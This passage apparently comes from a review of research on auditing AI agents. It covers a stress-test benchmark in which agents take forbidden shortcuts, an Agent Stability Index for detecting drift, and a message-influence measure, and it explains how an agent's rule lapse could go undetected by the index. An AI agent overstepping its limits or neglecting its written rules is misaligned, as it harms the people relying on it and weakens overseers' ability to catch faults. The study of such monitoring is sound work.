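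Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, so the percentages don't show how often agents overstep in normal use. They kept a task only if two trial models took a prepared shortcut in at least two of eight runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of those trial models, which may partly explain why it had the highest drift rate. A human reviewer who checked 20 tasks found the permitted path workable in only 70% of them. However, at least one model completed 86% of the analyzed tasks without overstepping, so most violations were avoidable.

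The study gives auditors reason to be suspicious even of agents that do their jobs well, since competence did not predict restraint. It can't show how self-imposed rules hold up over time, because every task took place in a single session and the limits came from the task's designers or from unstated professional norms. The tests also covered only forbidden actions, not omissions like Luna's.

### The Agent Stability Index

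*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) addresses gradual change in systems of several agents that work together for months. It proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures into one score between 0 and 1, including how similar an agent's answers to equivalent requests remain, how often it uses each tool, how well agents agree with one another, and how often humans have to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index scores a moving window of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

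In 847 simulated workflows, the score first fell noticeably after a median of 73 interactions, and systems that had drifted completed 51% of their tasks, compared with 87% for stable ones. Rath modeled the agents' behavior instead of observing deployed agents, so both results depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how quickly real agents drift.

The moving window is a sensible idea, but the index would be poor at detecting a lapse like Luna's. None of its 12 measures checks whether the agent follows a written rule. Each measure contributes at most 0.10 to the total, so if one collapsed completely, a score of 0.94, typical at the start of the simulations, would fall only to 0.84. Luna may also never have applied its attendance rule, in which case the baseline of the first 20 interactions would already contain the fault, and the index would count Luna's continued inaction as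 stability.

Rath also proposes correcting a drifting agent by showing it examples from the baseline period, which reduced drift by 70% in the simulation. If the baseline already contains lapses, the examples could teach the agent to repeat them. An auditor who compares the agent's behavior with the text of the rule avoids both problems, because that standard doesn't depend on how the agent used to behave.

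Hafez and colleagues offer a measure of how much each message in a conversation influences the next, which requires neither a baseline nor a written rule. When they replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the measured influence dropped by 87% to 92%, so the measure responds when the connection between messages is broken. But they haven't tested how often it would raise a false alarm or how long it would take to detect a real fault. It also doesn't show whether an agent followed its rules. A manager who answers every late arrival with "no worries" is responding closely to what employees write, even if the rules require a different response.
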